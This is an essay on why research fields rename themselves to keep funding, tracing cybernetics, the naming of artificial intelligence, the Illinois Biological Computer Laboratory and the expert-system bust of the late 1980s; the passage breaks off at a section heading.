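# Renaming Research Fields to Keep Funding: Cybernetics, Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety

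## Why research fields change their names, and what can be lost

Researchers sometimes rename their field but keep studying much the same thing. They do it when a funder loses interest, when a field's reputation collapses, when a government turns hostile to a topic, or when one group wants to distinguish itself from another. This happens in many sciences, but artificial intelligence (AI) has an unusually long history of it. The name "artificial intelligence" was introduced in 1955 alongside an older one, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Some AI researchers dropped the name around 1990, when the field lost funding and esteem during the slump known as the AI winter. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

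The sociologist Joanna Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) surveyed scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had come under political attack, most of them for studying sex or drug use. One scientist, presumably describing the same women by a different name, wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."

In the other case, Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, asked a conference audience in 1984 to imagine that nobody could get money for AI any more and that "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He called this unlikely, but *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that it was happening by the end of the decade. *Between the Booms*, in the same magazine, recounts that AI groups inside some companies carried on under other names. This was a bigger change than the sex researcher's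 new phrase in a grant proposal, because the AI groups gave up the name of a whole discipline, with its own conferences and thirty years of good and bad results.

### What a label does

A research label is the name under which people propose, fund, publish and index work. Funding agencies use it to choose reviewers for a proposal, editors use it to choose referees, and students use it to choose degrees. People who search a database by keyword can miss work filed under a different label. The patrons who pay for research, such as government agencies, the military, companies and foundations, treat the label as a promise about what they will get.

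Researchers can change who sees their work without changing the work. Government Executive (2026) reports that Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, now writes "weather extremes" in grant proposals where he might have written "climate change," and that he has seen proposals without the words "climate change" get through without trouble. But new wording can also hide work from people who want to find it. Some of the scientists in Kempner's study complained that cleansed wording made the most interesting grants hard to find in the NIH's public database.

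When a research field changes its name, it may keep or lose its methods, people, institutions, references, and the memory of what went wrong. Keeping one of these does not guarantee keeping the others.

Methods are probably the least likely to be lost. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The market collapsed, but in the 1990s the software industry took up the same basic idea under the name "business logic". The record for people and institutions is mixed. Communications of the ACM finds no evidence that AI courses vanished from universities or that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants for AI became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs, so part of the loss must have been people who never entered the field and would not appear in any list of departures.

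Citation lineage is the chain of references that connects current papers to the earlier work they build on. In *Knowledge inheritance in disciplines*, Zhou, Dong and Xia (2023) treat everything a discipline cites in a given year as its knowledge base for that year, and ask what share of it the discipline cites again later. If researchers working under a new name stop citing what their predecessors wrote under the old one, newcomers can no longer follow the references back to that earlier work.

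A missing citation doesn't always mean that people have forgotten an idea, though. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where people absorb an idea so completely that they stop citing its source. Engineers, for example, use calculus without citing Newton or Leibniz. Citation counts alone can't show whether an idea has been absorbed in this way or forgotten.

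Institutional memory is what laboratories, agencies and their staff know about past work, including its failures. Much of it is never published, so it is lost when files are discarded or people leave. A funder can also choose to discard it. When the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, gave up on Strategic Computing, its big AI programme of the 1980s, its leaders decided to sweep the programme "under the carpet", in the words of a history quoted in Communications of the ACM, and moved on to high-performance computing.

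Neural networks are an example of forgetting by researchers. These programs, which date from the 1950s, consist of simple connected units and learn the strength of the connections from examples. Computer scientists of the late 1970s considered them old and discredited, but those of the mid-1990s found them new and exciting, according to Communications of the ACM. Textbooks published in between had left them out, so a change of name can explain only part of the forgetting.

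### New words, new work, new people

Relabelling changes the name and leaves the work the same, while redirection changes the work itself to fit a new name or a patron's wishes. The two can look identical in a proposal, because the wording changes either way. Most of the scientists Kempner studied thought their edits were cosmetic, but one said that advice from NIH staff about wording could amount to "doing a different project".

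Funding with set priorities can either sustain existing research or redirect it. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016), a review of how science policy affects the content of research, describes a comparison of Dutch and Canadian scientists who drew on national programmes of this kind. The Canadians used the money to continue their existing lines of research because they depended on it. The Dutch had enough general funding to cover their existing work, so they used the programme money to expand in the directions their government had chosen. A later study found that the Dutch system had lost this slack, and that under such conditions state priorities can make fields outside the priority list disappear.

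Research can also change while its name stays the same. Reviewers favour proposals close to what the applicant has done before, so researchers who want to start something new "bootleg" it, paying for it out of a grant for something else. Research can change direction without pressure from funders too. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* summarises interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who described changes of direction between the award of a grant and publication as common, often because of a lucky accident or a failure. A new topic that follows a new label is therefore evidence that the research was redirected only if it can be shown that the topic would otherwise have stayed the same.

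A field can also split when a new group takes over a problem under its own name. According to Dr. Dobb's, John McCarthy said he coined "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. The cyberneticians kept their name but now had a competitor. A split puts citation lineage at particular risk, because newcomers have little reason to cite a tradition they are trying to get away from.

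### Why people do it

Accounts of renaming tend to mix several motives, and the birth of AI shows how easily that happens. McCarthy wanted distance from cybernetics, but he and his colleagues also needed money for a summer workshop. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* describes AI as an "intellectual brand" that began as a way to win funding for that workshop. He could have had both motives. But people who rename a field for money would probably drop the new name when the money moves, while people who rename it out of rivalry would probably keep it even if they lost funding.

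Political danger differs from a shortage of funds in that the funder may be happy with the research. Scientists in Kempner's study reported that NIH staff often recommended the safer wording. The threat came from politicians and campaigners outside the agency who were searching for particular words. If this is the motive, I would be surprised if researchers cleaned up their journal articles as thoroughly as their grant titles, because hostile outsiders search the titles.

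A field can become stigmatized without opponents, once people have stopped believing its promises, and the stigma can spread to its new name. In the 1980s, companies and researchers often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". When the slump came, talk of expert systems dropped off faster than talk of AI, according to Communications of the ACM.

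Sometimes people use another name because they do something else. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes researchers with roots in fields such as statistics and pattern recognition who often did not consider themselves AI researchers. It would be a mistake to count them as AI researchers who had changed their label. A historian who finds one method under two names has to ask whether anybody switched from one name to the other.

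### Umbrella terms

Funding can lead researchers to adopt new names as well as abandon old ones. The new name is often an umbrella term, a broad label that different research groups share to win support. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) traces how one such term, nanotechnology, rose from obscurity to institutional importance.

In the 1990s many scientists who worked at the scale of molecules saw no need for the word "nanotechnology" and were content to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry. The grand visions came from Eric Drexler, whose Foresight Institute promoted "molecular manufacturing". In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and a funding race with other governments followed. Research institutes put nanotechnology into their titles. Publishers had launched 18 journals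 devoted to the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

The new label was also applied to earlier work. Histories of nanotechnology now list the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics, for the scanning tunnelling microscope, as a highlight, although the laureates had placed their work in surface science and did not mention nanotechnology in their lecture. Drexler, however, ended up outside the field. Once the label attracted serious money, scientists working under it began calling his programme science fiction.

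At first the funders asked for little, and the scientists could pursue their own interests. By the late 2000s politicians wanted value for money. A Dutch consortium funded from 2003 to 2010 could present its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to frame a large part of its research around energy, water, health and food. Rip had earlier described this pattern as a promise-requirement cycle, in which the promises scientists make to get funding become requirements they have to meet.

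It is unclear whether any of this changed the science. Gläser and Laudel cite studies of nanotechnology and synthetic biology which found that researchers in such fields remain firmly rooted in their home disciplines. They also conclude that little is known about how a surge of state money alters the content of research, except that more people probably work on the intended topics. Rip and Voß expect the institutes and journals to outlast the fashion for the word. In sustainability research, their other case, they describe a grey zone between dedicated new efforts and groups that relabelled ongoing work only to become eligible for funds.

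### Shelter, severance, steering

There are three competing claims about the effects of renaming, but more than one can be true. Nanotechnology seems to fit the first in 2002 and the last in 2010.

One claim is that researchers use a new name to protect work that would otherwise stop. Evidence for this would include the same people using the same methods and citing the same literature before and after the change. It would also need to include comparable groups that kept the old name and lost their funding, since a group that changed its name may have survived for another reason, such as tenure. *The quality myth*, a study based on interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian experimental physicists, gives some reason to doubt the claim. It found that scientists' efforts to adapt to funders had limited success, and that the system favoured those who already had plenty of grants.

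Others fear that a new name cuts researchers off from what their predecessors knew. If so, citations to the older literature should fall faster than they normally do as literature ages, and the normal rate depends on the field. Zhou and colleagues, who tracked 19 disciplines from 1970 to 2014, found that the sciences and engineering mostly carry references over from one year to the next, while the social sciences and humanities cite much older work. The absence of citations to a thirty-year-old paper is therefore weaker evidence of lost knowledge in engineering than in philosophy. Researchers may also stop citing a paper because its ideas have become common knowledge, which is called obliteration by incorporation. The best evidence of lost knowledge would be a group repeating a failure that had already been documented, because researchers who had absorbed the lesson would not need to learn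 it again.

The claim that researchers end up doing the work a new name promises has the most testimony behind it, though most of that testimony concerns funding in general. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them depend on outside grants. How they adapted differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest, and it affected the content of their research, including its quality and innovativeness. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorted such responses into four kinds: changing the resource environment, acquiring resources, using them differently, and adapting the content of the research. Relabelling alone would count as acquiring resources, and redirecting the work as adapting its content, but Laudel holds that all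 four kinds affect the research itself. If so, some researchers who believe they have only relabelled their work may also have changed it.

Gläser and Laudel's review also found that researchers who anticipate what funders and reviewers want drift towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. However, the studies they reviewed rely mostly on scientists' accounts of their own behaviour, and scientists may be poor judges of what they would have done with different funding. A stronger test would compare the topics and methods of researchers who adopted a new label with those of similar researchers who did not. It would use their publications rather than their proposals, because proposals are where researchers tailor descriptions of their work to suit funders.

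Scientists who hide a topic well also hide it from people studying the field, which makes even a well-designed study hard to carry out. Kempner could not readily use a keyword search to check whether NIH funding for sexuality research had fallen, because the scientists had removed the keywords.

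## Cybernetics and its successors, 1946 to the 1970s

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system uses information about the results of its actions to correct what it does next. McLemee (2020), in *Review of Daniel Belgrad, ‘The Culture of Feedback’*, gives the thermostat as the typical example and notes that it is much simpler than any computer.

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees on a cold day, when the room is at 17. The thermostat compares the two temperatures and switches on the furnace, then switches it off when the room reaches 20. Heat leaks out through the walls, the temperature drops, and the furnace comes on again. The furnace changes the temperature and the temperature controls the furnace, so cause and effect run in a circle. Because the thermostat responds to the room's temperature, it doesn't need information about the weather. If someone opens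 a window, the room cools faster and the furnace runs for longer.

Feedback can also go wrong. Radiators stay hot for a while after the furnace stops, so the room might reach 22 degrees before it starts to cool, and then fall to 18 before the radiators warm up again. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who named the field, described the same fault in the steering engines of ships. If the correction is too abrupt, the rudder swings too far one way and then too far the other, until the mechanism breaks down.

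Wiener came to the subject through war work. He and Julian Bigelow were trying to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, and they had to allow for the pilot and the gunner as well as the machinery. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, recalls that they came to suspect that people control their own movements by feedback, so that someone reaching for a pencil keeps reducing the remaining distance. If that was right, some patients with damaged nervous systems ought to overshoot, as a rudder can. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any did, and he immediately named purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum.

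This was only one disorder, but it helped convince the three that engineers and physiologists were working on the same problem. The two fields had no shared vocabulary for it. Wiener complained that every existing term was too biased toward one side or the other, so in 1947 the group made up "cybernetics" from the Greek word for steersman. They apparently did not know that writers had used the word more than a century earlier for the regulation of society, as the American Society for Cybernetics' *History of Cybernetics* points out.

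### The Macy conferences

Between 1946 and 1953, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". The participants included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired the meetings.

In 1945 a group that included von Neumann was trying to found a "Teleological Society" to explore the idea that organisms and machines are basically equivalent. The society never formed, but its supporters rebranded the effort as cybernetics, according to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM.

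The conferences took the new name after Wiener's book came out in 1948. Umpleby's *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008) credits the suggestion to Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who had just arrived from Vienna. According to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL*, about the laboratory von Foerster later founded, the group also made him editor of its proceedings, partly to improve his English. The old title became the subtitle, and the same people went on discussing the same things. The change of name did no obvious harm.

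The people grouped under the term "cybernetics" were only loosely connected and stayed in their home disciplines. Mead later told the American Society for Cybernetics that she had hoped for real interdisciplinary research, but "the whole thing fragmented".

The historian Bernard Geoghegan, whose book *Code* is the subject of the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?*, gives the leading role in funding early cybernetics to foundations built on industrial fortunes, including Macy, Rockefeller and Ford. Despite Wiener's war work, the early money was not mainly military. The foundations funded science that promised technical solutions to social problems.

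### McCarthy's new name

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were the young Dartmouth mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory, the mathematics of encoding and transmitting messages. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

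McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" differently at different times. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, traces it to *Automata Studies*, which he had edited with Shannon. Shannon had wanted a modest title, and McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian, so for the workshop he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". McCarthy (1988), in a draft of *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, gives the better-known explanation, that he chose the name partly to escape cybernetics. He writes that its concentration on analog feedback had seemed misguided to him, and that he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

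Both accounts date from more than thirty years after the event. The one about *Automata Studies* matches what McCarthy had told Pamela McCorduck for her history *Machines Who Think*, in a passage that Artzi (2025) reprints in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*. The one about cybernetics comes from a hostile review, in which McCarthy was answering a historian who had listed earlier thinkers as supposed influences on him, so he had a reason to emphasize his distance from them. Still, wanting to avoid an argument with Wiener is a specific and not very flattering motive, which makes it less likely that he invented it.

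McCarthy also needed money, but the new name doesn't seem to have helped him much with his first patron, the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation had already funded Wiener and Rosenblueth's work on feedback in the body, so he had little reason to avoid the word "cybernetics" with its staff. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500 (he later remembered it as $15,000) and got $7,500. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, told him that people there found "this new field of mathematical models for thought" hard to grasp, and offered the money as "a modest gamble".

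The larger sums came through personal contacts. In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky met Jerome Wiesner, the head of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, in a hallway and asked for a secretary, a key punch and two programmers. Wiesner had a general military contract that let him agree immediately, and he also gave them six graduate students. McCarthy believed the new name helped, because Wiesner was enthusiastic when he might have given them a blank stare. But the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"* describes Wiesner's laboratory as one of the two main American homes of cybernetics, so he clearly did not require people to abandon that word to get his support.

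In the early 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became head of a new computing office at ARPA (now DARPA). He and his successors considered AI relevant to military problems. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if he and his colleagues had needed to persuade the physicists and biologists on the National Science Foundation's advisory committees.

The methods of cybernetics and AI differed less sharply in 1955 than McCarthy later made it sound. Analog devices, such as Wiener's steering engine, respond to quantities that vary continuously, while digital computers manipulate symbols according to a program. McCarthy held that AI depended on programming computers, and that neither Wiener nor McCulloch had thought in those terms. But the third topic in the Dartmouth proposal was "neuron nets", and the proposal credited McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts, among others,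 with earlier work. Minsky, who had written his doctoral thesis on such nets, told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him but Wiener had not. McCarthy included this remark in the published version of the review, which Syscoi's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* quotes.

Umpleby, in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, gives a practical reason why the AI group came to favour symbolic methods. Engineers could try to make an intelligent machine by programming a computer to follow a procedure that a person had worked out, or by building a large network that organised itself by learning from its surroundings. Nobody yet knew how to build the learning network, so people drawn to AI wrote programs. They excluded neural networks from the field after it was named, and that exclusion was not the reason for the name.

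Cyberneticians also attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence. Ronald Kline, drawing on unpublished archives in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), calls the relationships between the three fields complex, and the guest list supports this. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Grace Solomonoff, establishes who came from the notes of one of the few people who stayed all summer. The visitors included McCulloch, Bigelow and the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby, but not Wiener. Ashby mentioned his new book *Introduction to Cybernetics* and described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired itself until it became stable. Ray Solomonoff himself had written in 1950 that cybernetics had been his chief interest for four or five years.

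The participants could not agree on a name either. Some preferred cybernetics, automata studies or machine intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought a program that proved theorems in logic, liked "complex information processing" and went on using it for some years. McCarthy explained this by saying they were already established, which suggests that a new name is more useful to researchers who are not. He also claimed that the organisations that resisted "artificial intelligence" longest contributed little to the subject. That claim does not fit Newell and Simon well, since by his own account they were almost the only people at the workshop with results from a working program.

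Librarians took even longer to separate artificial intelligence from cybernetics. Powers (1984) showed in a talk to the American Society for Cybernetics that the 1965 edition of the Dewey library classification still listed artificial intelligence under cybernetics, next to bionics and information theory.

Rivalry and method probably counted for more than money in the choice of the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy wanted a name that announced an ambitious goal and left Wiener out of it. Artzi looked for something nefarious in the story and found only "conventional academic marketing and territorial marking". The name affected funding later, when the people who used it turned out to be very well connected.

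### Cybernetics as a refuge in the Soviet Union

While some Americans were avoiding the word "cybernetics", Soviet researchers were starting to adopt it. The historian Slava Gerovitch has described how Soviet writers condemned cybernetics in the early 1950s as a reactionary pseudoscience from the capitalist West. After Stalin's death, mathematicians and computing specialists argued for it successfully, and by the end of the decade it was respectable enough that researchers in other fields could use it to protect their work. Geneticists were the most vulnerable, because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by the Communist Party, had driven their subject out of official biology. Some of them could now present heredity as the storage and transmission of information, and therefore as cybernetics. Linguists and mathematical economists also protected their work by linking it to cybernetics.

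Umpleby writes that some people in the Soviet Union thought cybernetics would supply the theory they needed to run a centrally planned economy, and that the government funded it generously. The name could therefore protect research done under it. This is the clearest case of such protection in the field's early history, but the protection depended on cybernetics staying in favour, and it had been out of favour only a few years before.

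Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics then helped the label in the United States. John F. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and people in Washington soon began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". A luncheon club with members from the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, IBM and elsewhere founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, more because of the Cold War than to continue the Macy conferences. The National Science Foundation helped it start a journal. The CIA's part was covert, according to the British Society for Literature and Science's review of *The Cybernetics Moment*, Kline's 2015 history of the field.

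### The Biological Computer Laboratory

The leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s was von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. It opened on 1 January 1958 as a division of the electrical engineering department, and its first contract, from the Office of Naval Research, began the same day. Ashby moved there from England and held a professorship until 1972. One of the laboratory's best-known machines, the Numarete, counted the objects placed in front of it. It used a network of light-sensitive cells that all worked at the same time, whereas an ordinary computer would have counted the objects one by one.

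Müller reproduces a list of the laboratory's 25 grants and contracts, whose titles show what the researchers called their work when they asked for money. Seventeen came from the armed forces, 15 of them from the Air Force. The word "cybernetics" appears in only three titles, but one of these was an Air Force contract called "Cybernetics Research", which ran from 1966 to 1969, so von Foerster can't have thought the word would put off his main funder. "Artificial intelligence" appears in none. The early titles include the terms "biological computers" and "property detector nets". In the early and middle 1960s the Air Force paid for "Systems with Mind-Like Behavior", and from 1967 the fashionable adjective was "cognitive", as in a NASA grant for a "Study Toward the Mechanization of Cognitive Processes".

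The laboratory also had a public label, "bionics", meaning attempts to analyse biological processes, formalise them and run them on computers. Müller calls it a buzzword that brought the group much of its attention, and an alternative to "artificial intelligence" that eventually lost out. The word now mostly refers to artificial limbs and organs.

The research changed over these years, but it's not obvious that the labels caused the change. A chart of the laboratory's research in 1969 still includes nerve nets, the theory of automata and the brain of the tiger salamander. The new areas were language and speech, which von Foerster had come to see as the glue that holds a society together. He had wide freedom to follow such interests because the military services then had large budgets for basic research with no particular use. The laboratory never supplied anything that the armed forces used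 or considered valuable.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress ended that freedom in the late 1960s with the Mansfield Amendment, an attempt to calm students who were protesting against military research on campus during the Vietnam War. According to Müller, the amendment limited military money to projects with direct military applications. Umpleby, who had been a student at the laboratory, describes a milder rule that required researchers to explain how their work related to a military mission.

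A researcher can often satisfy a demand for an explanation by choosing the right words, but von Foerster does not seem to have tried very hard. According to Umpleby, he said that research on cognition was not applicable to a military mission, and the laboratory lost its eligibility for military funding. Scientists under pressure elsewhere have found ways to describe their work that suited the funder, so his refusal to relabel the research probably contributed to the loss. The funding did not stop at once, and the last Air Force grant, "Toward Direct Access Intelligence Systems", ran until September 1972.

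Von Foerster tried to redirect the work towards civilian patrons. He and his colleague Paul Weston proposed systems that would let ordinary people question a shared store of knowledge in everyday language, from terminals in places they regularly used. The systems would reply with an answer or with another question that helped the user towards one. There was some hope that a new federal programme, Research Applied to National Needs, would take over funding from the Pentagon, but its staff did not know the history of cybernetics research or how to continue it.

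The anonymous reviewers were also critical. A specialist in perception doubted that the machines could cope with the known range of human cognition, and a reviewer who was probably a social scientist could not see the project's social use. Another, who knew the work of the MIT researchers Terry Winograd and Seymour Papert, called the proposal "incredible" and rejected it outright. Reviewers from several disciplines disliked the plan, so rivalry with the AI group at MIT does not fully explain their objections. They also had reason to doubt it. Von Foerster still thought decades later that his chances had been extremely good, but nobody built a system that could reliably answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language until the large language models of the 2020s.

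A second obstacle, according to Umpleby, was that American scientists knew little philosophy. From the early 1970s von Foerster was developing second-order cybernetics, which studies the observer as well as the thing observed. Scientists trained to keep the observer out of their results could see this as a mistake. Umpleby says European researchers accepted the approach more easily because students in continental Europe take two years of the history of philosophy in high school. Theoretical cybernetics did move largely to Europe in the 1980s and 1990s, which fits his account. But American agencies had funded the laboratory for over a decade while knowing no more philosophy than they did in 1970, and it was the terms of the funding that changed. The lack of philosophy therefore better explains why second-order cybernetics failed to find new patrons than why the laboratory lost its old ones.

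The laboratory also had two weaknesses of its own. The first was its dependence on von Foerster. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, a regular guest, remembered him as the only person who understood everyone there, and could not recall anything like a general meeting. The second was that its money came from outside the university, which left it with few supporters there when it needed them. In the late 1960s it offered a course in "heuristics", whose students produced a *Whole University Catalogue* that mentioned drugs and, according to its critics, contained obscenities. Parents' groups protested, and von Foerster had to justify himself at a hearing.

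The laboratory's last grant came from the POINT Foundation in San Francisco, for a project called "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". Von Foerster put the old name back in a title only for this small private funder. He asked to retire in June 1974, and within about two years the university had closed the laboratory, even to doctoral students who had not finished their degrees. Staff offered its instruments to other laboratories, and the building has since been demolished.

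### What went on under other names

Kline dates the end of cybernetics in the United States to 1975. Umpleby disagrees, and points to societies, journals and conferences that have grown slowly since the 1950s, mostly in Europe. They are partly talking about different things. By the mid-1970s the name "cybernetics" could no longer attract American government money, while the field's ideas had very mixed success.

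Wiener's own part of the field, the control of machines, is now ordinary electrical engineering, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers still has a Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. But control engineers were using the word "feedback" before Wiener named his field, and he cited their textbook, so this was not really a case of cybernetics surviving under another name. Cybernetics added the claim that feedback also operates in bodies and societies. By 1961, in the preface to the second edition of his book, Wiener was worried that engineers now knew his ideas so well that it would seem "trite and commonplace", an early sign of obliteration by incorporation.

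Information theory developed alongside cybernetics more than out of it. Shannon and Wiener arrived at similar measures of information at about the same time, Shannon through work on encoding messages and Wiener through work on separating signals from noise. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of Kline's book, contrasts Shannon's theory, which applies in any context, with Wiener's vision of organisms and their surroundings, which has been hard to formulate precisely. Engineers could use Shannon's version without accepting a whole philosophy, which may be why it kept its own name and community.

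Cybernetics had a more direct influence on cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists and others. McCulloch and Pitts published a paper in 1943 that treated nerve cells as units of logic. Kay, a historian of science, calls it a foundation of cybernetics, cognitive science, artificial intelligence and neural networks, and says it is "often cited but seldom read". The chain of citations is therefore unbroken here, but a citation of the paper is poor evidence that anyone learned much from it.

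The concept of an agent is harder to trace. AI researchers today use the word for a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, a definition that a thermostat just about meets. In 1943, Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback, using only ordinary cause and effect. The two ideas are closely similar, but people who build machines to achieve goals could easily have arrived at the same idea independently.

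In one case, Umpleby is fairly sure that researchers reinvented the ideas. Von Foerster's circle held conferences in the early 1960s on self-organising systems, in which order emerges without a central controller. The subject is now called complexity, and its best-known centre is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, whose writers, Umpleby says, rarely refer to cybernetics. He blames this on the lack of university programmes. Cybernetics was too broad for departments built around single disciplines, and the few programmes that universities set up usually closed when their founders retired or died. That left the next generation without teachers to tell them about the earlier work.

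The Illinois group's later ideas spread to unexpected fields. Family therapists in Palo Alto took up second-order cybernetics after von Foerster retired to California, and management consultants later did the same. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made von Foerster's account of the observer central to his own theory of society. Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, which defines living things as systems that continually produce themselves, first appeared in the laboratory's internal reports and is now much better known than the laboratory.

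The American Society for Cybernetics fared worse with the same ideas. When it decided in 1987 to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, its membership fell to about a hundred. Umpleby also writes that people who apply cybernetics in the United States are mostly unaware of what those working on its theory are doing.

The staff of the Illinois laboratory archived its papers before it closed, and a full set of its publications came out on microfiche in 1976. But when the scholar Stefano Franchi asked about the laboratory at Illinois ten years after it closed, he found nobody there who remembered it.

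## Artificial intelligence under other names, 1987 to 2012

Artificial intelligence had its own collapse in the late 1980s, about a decade after the University of Illinois closed its cybernetics laboratory, when companies that had spent heavily on expert systems began to give up on them. Some AI researchers probably did keep their grants through the slump by calling their work something else, as people often say. But the best-documented change of name happened in Britain in 1982, before the slump began, and other researchers had already been using several of the supposed disguises.

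### The expert-system boom

The designers of expert systems wrote a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules with the form "if these things are true, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, worked out which rules applied. For example, if a customer ordered more disk drives than one cabinet could hold, a rule might add a second cabinet. That might then trigger another rule, about cables or power supplies, and the engine would carry on until no more rules applied.

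This separation let engineers reuse the engine with different rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford took the medical rules out of Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections, leaving an empty "shell" for which people could write rules on other subjects. The rule writers, called knowledge engineers, interviewed an expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the expert about the mistakes. Feigenbaum claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a good professional.

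The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Yale McDermott) built for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The program turned customers' orders for computers into lists of parts that fitted together. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON went into use in 1981 and was for several years the only commercial expert system by which companies could judge the technology, so those that invested had very little evidence to go on.

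*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a paper for the main American AI conference, puts investment in AI at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Governments also invested because they were afraid of Japan, which had announced a Fifth Generation project to build computers that people could talk to. Feigenbaum, who co-founded three expert-system companies, campaigned for a huge American response. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI research, including that programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

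At the 1984 panel where Drew McDermott imagined everybody renaming their projects (transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI*, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank of Yale complained that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had merely read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department. Someone from DARPA had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, thought the officials in charge were level-headed and that government money, once started, would probably continue for a while.

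### The bust

Expert systems needed specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its rules and the software that ran them, and few other companies could afford anything similar, partly because the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. The systems were also brittle, giving unreliable answers to cases near or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. Senator adds that many solved only a small part of someone's job. Doctors, for instance, spend little of their time on diagnosis, so a program that diagnosed well didn't save them much work.

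Firms that sold expert-system shells without built-in knowledge found that customers wanted the knowledge included. Makers of computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations. DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987.

Thomas Haigh, a historian who wrote columns on AI for Communications of the ACM, compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that might not prove practical, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both. The database companies, including Oracle, thrived, so hype alone doesn't explain the expert systems bust. Buyers could learn to run a database, but most couldn't learn to maintain an expert system.

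According to Haigh, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and had fully recovered by the early 2010s. Some of those who stopped attending after 1986 were presumably salesmen and investors, since the conferences of the boom had come to resemble trade shows. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because two general conferences dominated the field at the peak, while by the early 2010s attendance was spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Some of the people at these later conferences may never have thought of themselves as leaving or rejoining AI.

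By 2010, mentions of "artificial intelligence" in print had dropped to less than a third of their peak and were still falling, although attendance had nearly recovered. One would expect this if research had grown again but researchers were describing it in other words.

Government funding for AI held up longer than private funding. Federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, although excluding the Strategic Computing program it fell from $165 million to $159 million. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

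### One winter or two

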